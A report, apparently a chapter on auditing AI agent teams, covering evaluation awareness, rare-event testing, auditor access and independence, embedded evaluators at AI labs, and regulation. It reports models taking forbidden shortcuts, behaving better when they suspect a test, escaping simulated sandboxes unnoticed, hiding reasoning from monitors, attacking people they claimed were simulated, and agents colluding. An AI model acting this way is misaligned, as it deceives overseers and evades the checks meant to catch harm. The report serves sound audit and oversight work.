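A test result applies to the team the auditor tested, and a model update can change behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. The update was an improvement, but an auditor relying on the old figure would have overestimated the new rate by 23 percentage points.

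Changing an agent's partner can affect its behaviour as much as changing its weights. The pricing algorithms described earlier lost most of their coordination when researchers paired them with unfamiliar algorithms. Memory is harder to control because it changes without anyone deciding to change it. The invoice team's notes file grows every day, so after a few months the checker is reading notes that weren't included in any test.

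The company can record the exact weights, prompts, tools and notes that the auditor tested, and keep them fixed until the next audit. If it rents a model, it can ask the provider for a version that will not change. It could also restore the tested notes file every night, but the team would forget what it had learned about suppliers that day.

### Attackers who choose the rare case

Suppose one invoice in 1,000 comes from a supplier who uses the phrase "terms as before" to get inflated invoices approved, and the trick works 45% of the time. A random sample of 300 invoices has about a one in four chance of including any from that supplier. At 10,000 invoices a month, the company would pay four or five inflated invoices each month.

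*SCARCE* (2026) handles this by assuming that most of a model's users are harmless and an adjustable fraction are hostile, then estimating the failure rate across all users. This makes the assumption about attackers explicit, but the hostile fraction can grow quickly once an attack works.

The auditor should therefore search for attacks as well as sample ordinary tasks, and report the two results separately. The search cannot replace the sample because it can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

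### Agents that recognise a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

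An auditor cannot rely on an agent's written reasoning to find and discard the runs in which it suspected a test, because models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

Monitors that see only actions also miss more than they did. In the most weakly protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. (It refused in 64% of runs, so these escapes made up about 16% of the total. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards.)

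A model can consider that a situation might be a test without behaving differently because of it. To measure the effect on behaviour, peralice added a sentence to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

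*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewers linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic published little about whether that awareness made the choices better or worse. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in one set of tests because of better training or because they recognised the tests.

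In the worst case, the invoice team's agents would suspect a test in 96% of 300 runs, behave perfectly in those runs, and never suspect a test in real work. Only the other 12 runs would then be informative, and the bound would rise from 1% to 22%.

Agents can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the attack on Hugging Face, describes a model that decided its task was artificial and then tried hacks outside the permitted scope. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often justified attacking real people by arguing, badly, that they were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. Anthropic gives a practical reason for this, describing four incidents in which testers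 told Claude it was in an offline simulation when a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. If an agent recognises a test and fails it, the failure should therefore still count against the team, but a pass deserves less weight.

Benchmark designers mostly respond by making tests more realistic. Nakamura and colleagues modelled their tasks on real work and let the agents interact freely instead of using a fixed set of questions. UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the setting in which a model will work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) also measured how well four models could tell tests from deployment.

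That ability may depend on the prompt as well as the model. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the AI character whose description made it wary of exploitation suspected a test most openly, and suspicion grew during each session. The researchers ran each question only once per character, so the evidence is tentative, but it supports measuring test awareness separately for each agent in a team.

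The invoice company would do better to slip a few wrong invoices into the real queue than to use a realistic copy. Ordinary software can stop any resulting payment before it reaches the bank, and the auditor can compare the error rate on these invoices with the error rate in an openly labelled test.

### Getting more from each run

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 runs, testers need about 300,000 ordinary runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Rare-event methods try to reduce this number. *Importance sampling* tests an altered system that fails more often, then corrects the result for the alteration. Suppose the altered system fails once in ten runs, with each kind of failure 10,000 times as common as in the original. In 1,000 runs, it fails about 100 times. Counting each failure as 1/10,000 of a failure gives 0.01 failures per 1,000 runs, or one in 100,000, as the estimate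 for the original system.

This works only if the altered system produces every important kind of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse otherwise. If the alteration makes the checker careless about amounts but not about bank accounts, the auditor will probably see no bank account errors and underestimate the total. If one does appear, its weight may be so large that it dominates the estimate.

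*Splitting* does not change the system. The tester pauses runs partway, copies those that seem likely to fail, and drops some of the rest. Suppose 100 invoice runs each start with a weight of 0.01. At the pause, four have long queues, so their combined weight is 0.04. The tester continues 50 copies of those four, each weighted 0.04/50 = 0.0008, and 50 of the ordinary runs, which share the remaining 0.96. If ten of the long-queue copies end in a wrong payment and no other runs do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0008, or 0.8%.

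Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) prove in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a version of this method gives the right answer on average, however the tester decides which runs look promising, though a bad choice wastes samples. They estimated how often a small model would write a toxic story, which happened about once in 80,000 attempts. Guided by the model's internal states, the best version needed about half as many samples as ordinary testing. With a random guide, the method needed more than five times as many. Even the best version's estimates varied between repeats by more than the probability itself. To use splitting on a team, the auditor must also be able to copy every agent's state and all shared files mid-run.

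Jones and colleagues extrapolate instead. For each query in a small test, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it has not yet given one, and study how the highest probability rises with the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁴ among 100 queries and 10⁻³ among 1,000. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.25 at 10,000 queries and 1.69 at 100,000, where the highest probability would be about 2%.

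They fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries and that users do not adapt to the model's answers. Each forecast also relies on only ten points, so an unlucky test set can make it inaccurate. For an agent team, the auditor would usually have to repeat each task many times to measure its probability of failure. These repeats show which scenarios are the most dangerous, but they cannot replace a varied set of scenarios.

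### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification can cover infinitely many cases without sampling any. The analyst states a set of inputs and a property of the outputs, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set.

Suppose a tiny network decides whether to approve an invoice. Its inputs are d, the overcharge in thousands of pounds, and q, how full the queue is, from 0 to 1. It calculates

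> h₁ = max(0, 2d − q)
>
> h₂ = max(0, q − d)
>
> score = 0.5 + h₂ − h₁

and approves the invoice if the score is above zero. The analyst wants to prove that it rejects every overcharge between £1,000 and £5,000. In that range, d is at least 1 and q at most 1, so h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is always 0. The score can never exceed −0.5, which proves the property.

The proof does not extend to smaller overcharges. With an overcharge of £400 and a full queue, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 0.6 and the score is 1.1, so the network approves an invoice that it would reject if the queue were empty. An auditor who read only "verified to reject overcharges" would not know this.

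Real networks are much harder to analyse because each neuron of this kind can be at zero or active. With 300 neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, though a good solver can rule out most of them in groups. In a well-known early success in 2017, researchers at Stanford applied a solver called Reluplex to ACAS Xu, a system for preventing drone collisions that used 45 networks of 300 neurons each. They proved that most of these networks would never advise "no conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

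Later tools have verified image classifiers with millions of weights, but usually only for small changes to one image, much like the certified bounds for agents. Language models often have billions of weights. It is also hard to define a useful set of inputs for them, because a supplier note can contain almost any text and nobody has a formula for "misleading". A proof about a team would have to follow each agent's possible outputs into the next agent at every step of the run. For now, formal verification suits small networks with numerical inputs and the ordinary software that checks what larger agents do.

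### Changes that call for a new audit

Small changes do not all need a full audit, but the auditor should decide in advance which tests each kind of change requires:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights in any agent, including a supplier's update | All tests of behaviour, and the calibration of any probes |
| New prompt or workflow | Tests of the whole team, with the old and new versions on the same cases |
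| New agent, or a different pairing of agents | Tests of the whole team, even if each agent has passed elsewhere |
| New tool, permission or shared file | Configuration analysis, then a search for attacks |
| Notes or memory unlike those in the tests | A sample of the tests, using the current notes |
| New kinds of task, or a heavier workload | Tests under the new conditions |

A short check after an update can catch a large change but will probably miss a small one. If the new version fails on 1% of tasks, 30 runs have only a 26% chance of producing even one failure.

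The company should also order a new audit if the live failure rate rises without an obvious cause. Suppose the last audit put the rate below 1%, and a person checks 1,000 randomly chosen payments each month. If the true rate were 1%, about ten of those payments would be wrong in a typical month, and 18 or more would be wrong in only about one month in 70. A month with 18 wrong payments is a good reason to test the team again, even if every entry in the change log looks harmless.

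## Access, independence and rules for auditors

To repeat a test after an update, an auditor needs the same access as before. The company's own staff can usually get it, but an outside auditor gets only what the company agrees to provide, unless a law or contract requires more.

### What each level of access supports

From least to most, an auditor of an agent team might have:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the results can support |
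|---|---|---|
| Settings | Analyse firewall rules, access policies and written workflows | A proof of what the agents may do, but not how often they do it |
| A running copy | Give the whole team chosen tasks, some with planted errors | An upper bound on the failure rate, in conditions like those tested |
| Messages and logs | Compare what each agent read, wrote and did | An account of which agent influenced which, as far as the records are complete |
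| Power to replace or corrupt agents | Swap an agent, reword its notes, force a deviation or train an attacker | Evidence of what causes a behaviour, and proof of a weakness if an attack works |
| Activations and weights | Train probes, edit hidden states, swap caches and calculate attacks directly | Evidence about signals that appear in no message |

An auditor with one kind of access may still lack the kinds listed above it. For example, METR's investigators had logs of the attack on Hugging Face but could not run the main model involved. A company that rents its models from a supplier can often give an auditor every kind of access except the one in the last row, because the supplier keeps the weights.

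The invoice team's auditor would not need the access in the last row. Rewording the notes and replacing the checker would reveal the convention, and neither requires the weights. If the drafter and the checker exchanged caches instead of notes, there would be no wording to change, and the auditor would need access to the activations.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who propose a common way to describe evaluators' access, point out that outsiders often get too little access to the model, too little information and too little time. A shortage of time alone can limit what an audit can conclude. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 requires 30,000 runs without a failure, which would take nearly three weeks at a minute per run on a single copy of the team.

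### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Typical audit | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months, querying several versions of a system and relying on the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment |
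| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to models' internals, samples of logs and interviews across the company | Negligence, and favourable results that the company picked out | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
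| AAL-4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a certain ability. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's own evaluations gave the same results when repeated, and that staff had followed the release procedure.

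Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

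The paper also describes ways an audit can be right about what it examined but wrong about the risk. Two apply directly to agent teams. Safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and a small change to a prompt, filter or tool can make a result out of date. AAL-2 auditors partly guard against the second problem by checking that the model they tested is the one in use.

However, none of the methods listed for the four levels is specifically a joint test of several agents. An auditor could examine the invoice team's drafter, checker and releaser individually in great depth and still miss the convention. A company that wants a joint test should write it into the auditor's contract.

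### Grading independence

A well-informed auditor can still be too close to the company, or to its AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. Two of the scales are:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people under audit review themselves | Nothing, because it is the agent's own account |
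| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tampering by the agent, but not by the provider that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Later changes to a record, because an outside witness holds a digital fingerprint of it |
| 3 | An organisation that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | Fabrication before that point as well, because protected hardware produced the record |

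The remaining scale gives a higher score to auditors that share less technology, such as the underlying model, tools and filters, with the system under audit. An AI auditor built on the same model as the agents gets 0, and a person who repeats a check by hand gets 3 for that check.

The reason for this scale is that copies of a model tend to miss the same things. Suppose a fault has a probability γ of falling into a blind spot that all the copies share. If it does not, each copy misses it independently with probability q. The chance that k copies all miss it is

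> γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

If every copy of an AI auditor misses the same 20% of faults (γ), and each copy independently misses 10% of the rest (q), then one copy misses 28% of all faults and three copies together miss 20.1%. More copies can never bring this below 20%. Pairing one copy with a different AI auditor that also misses 28%, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the share missed to about 8% (0.28 × 0.28).

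This is optimistic, because some faults are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of one program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Suppose the invoice company pays an outside firm (2), whose staff compare approvals with invoices by hand (3), using logs that the company's software provider could alter (1). The audit gets a 1, and the company can raise that only by improving the logs. An audit graded 3, 3 and 1 gets the same overall grade as one graded 1 throughout, although it is clearly better, so a reader should ask for all three grades.

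By these definitions, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack would get at most 1 for evidence, because OpenAI controlled the logs.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That audit uses a real audit team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs. The figure depends on assumed values, including that 90% of the second agent's misses come from shared causes, so it illustrates their model rather than measuring real audits.

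A secure record can still omit important information. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider of verification services that had to exclude 82 web addresses because its readings might have been incomplete. In 74 cases, the reading had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A signature would prove that nobody had altered such a record, but the record would cover only the start of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include whether the observation finished, its source and what it left out. For example, the invoice team's log would have to include whether it covers reads as well as changes.

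### Embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

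Evaluators do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic may share details when the stakes justify it. As a further precaution, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

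Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, needs approval before it publishes.

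OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can access model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. As described, none of these projects specifically examines coordination between agents, although the Hugging Face attack involved such coordination.

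Apollo's project with OpenAI shows the limits on auditors' access most clearly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Their access covers agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or practical reasons, but not because it is unfavourable.

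OpenAI's rules on talking to staff are stricter than Anthropic's. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This could deter the employees whose information would be most awkward for OpenAI from speaking to the assessors.

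Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the US public radio network NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. An auditor would want to read it to find out, for example, why staff let the evaluation continue after the alert that preceded the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

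Auditors also differ in who funds them. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts access and computing credits from AI companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work. Even METR would not fully meet the top grade for control of the auditor, because the companies chose it.

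### The dispute over deep access

A separate METR project at Anthropic provides some evidence for both sides of this dispute. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration, a comparison it could make only because it had seen a private version too.

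Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could have worsened the risks by helping other developers speed up too. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

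The redactions matter more than usual because METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they cannot see it. Still, METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly where they are relying on its judgement.

Companies also worry that an evaluator could be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near misses. Brundage and colleagues count at least two leading AI developers that have also had research secrets stolen.

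Secrecy is a better reason to control where auditors work than to refuse them access. Auditors can use company computers on company premises, or send in test software and receive only the results. A probe for an agent team could be run this way without the activations leaving the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used protected hardware to keep each side's material hidden from the other, but the trial covered only small systems not in commercial use.

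At present, the company under audit decides what counts as secret, and it has a stake in that decision. These arrangements leave open who should decide. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disputes over access, and say that an auditor should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive the unredacted report, so it could judge whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a bad result.

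### Agents with several owners

An auditor needs more than deep access to one company when the agents belong to several. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance by how many rules the agents' owners can be assumed to share. An organisation has less reach in each successive tier.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. The invoice company is in this position, so it can copy the whole team, freeze the weights and run any joint test in-house or through an auditor. (If it rents its models, it still needs the supplier's help to examine activations.)

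Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. For example, a company's suppliers might use agents to submit invoices through a common platform. The company can read what these agents send but cannot copy them, replace them or inspect their notes. The platform's operator is the obvious host for a joint test. It could ask each member for a copy of its agent and run the copies together without showing members one another's prompts. A supplier whose agent had learned which remarks speed up payment would have little reason to volunteer, so the platform should make taking part a condition of membership.

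In *open environments*, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. If the company accepts invoices from any agent on the internet, nobody can assemble all the agents for a test. The company can monitor real payments and test its own team against simulated suppliers, including one trained to cause overpayments, but the simulated suppliers may not behave like the real ones.

In one of the two open settings that Reid and colleagues consider, the owner has locked down the agent's scope. The invoice company would then rely more on what it can prove from its own configuration, such as a cap on each payment.

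### What existing rules require

Some industries already require checks of both configuration and behaviour. The 2024 version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) requires organisations that handle card data to review the configuration of their firewalls and similar controls at least every six months. They must also have a penetration test, in which testers try to break in, at least once a year and after any significant change. The tester can be an employee if the role is organisationally independent.

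A penetration test looks for ways past the defences. It would not normally reveal that two agents with valid permissions had stopped checking invoices.

The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading come closer, because they deal with what an algorithm does. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must test a trading algorithm before using or substantially updating it. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must also review its systems every year, including a stress test with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months.

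Trading rules also provide a partial model for joint tests under federated governance. A companion regulation requires trading venues to offer their members realistic test environments, but each firm tests its own algorithms there, not together with the other members' real algorithms. Two algorithms that had learned to keep prices high, like those in the pricing experiments, could pass these tests, because the tests check that trading is orderly, and orderly trading need not be competitive.

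Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. They must also resist manipulation, such as inputs designed to cause mistakes. These requirements can cover problems between agents, but the Article does not prescribe a joint test. The Article may not apply to the invoice company, because paying suppliers is not among the high-risk uses the Act lists.

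The Act originally applied these duties to most listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act has since been amended, so a company should take its deadline from the current text, not older guides.

Other rules leave access or independence undefined. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues note, does not specify what that means. A 2026 UK toolkit for public-sector AI recommends testing by people outside the project team. Ghanem and Al-Bander object that the toolkit does not specify how independent these testers must be or how much a log proves.

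Some of this guidance covers agent teams, but none of it yet sets detailed requirements for testing them. The EU code includes collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers of the most capable models should consider. NIST's proposed control overlays are meant to cover both single agents and multi-agent systems. Reid and colleagues write that researchers and standards bodies still need to develop methods for evaluating several agents together and standards for identifying agents. Until they do, a company that wants its agents tested as a team will have to specify the test itself.
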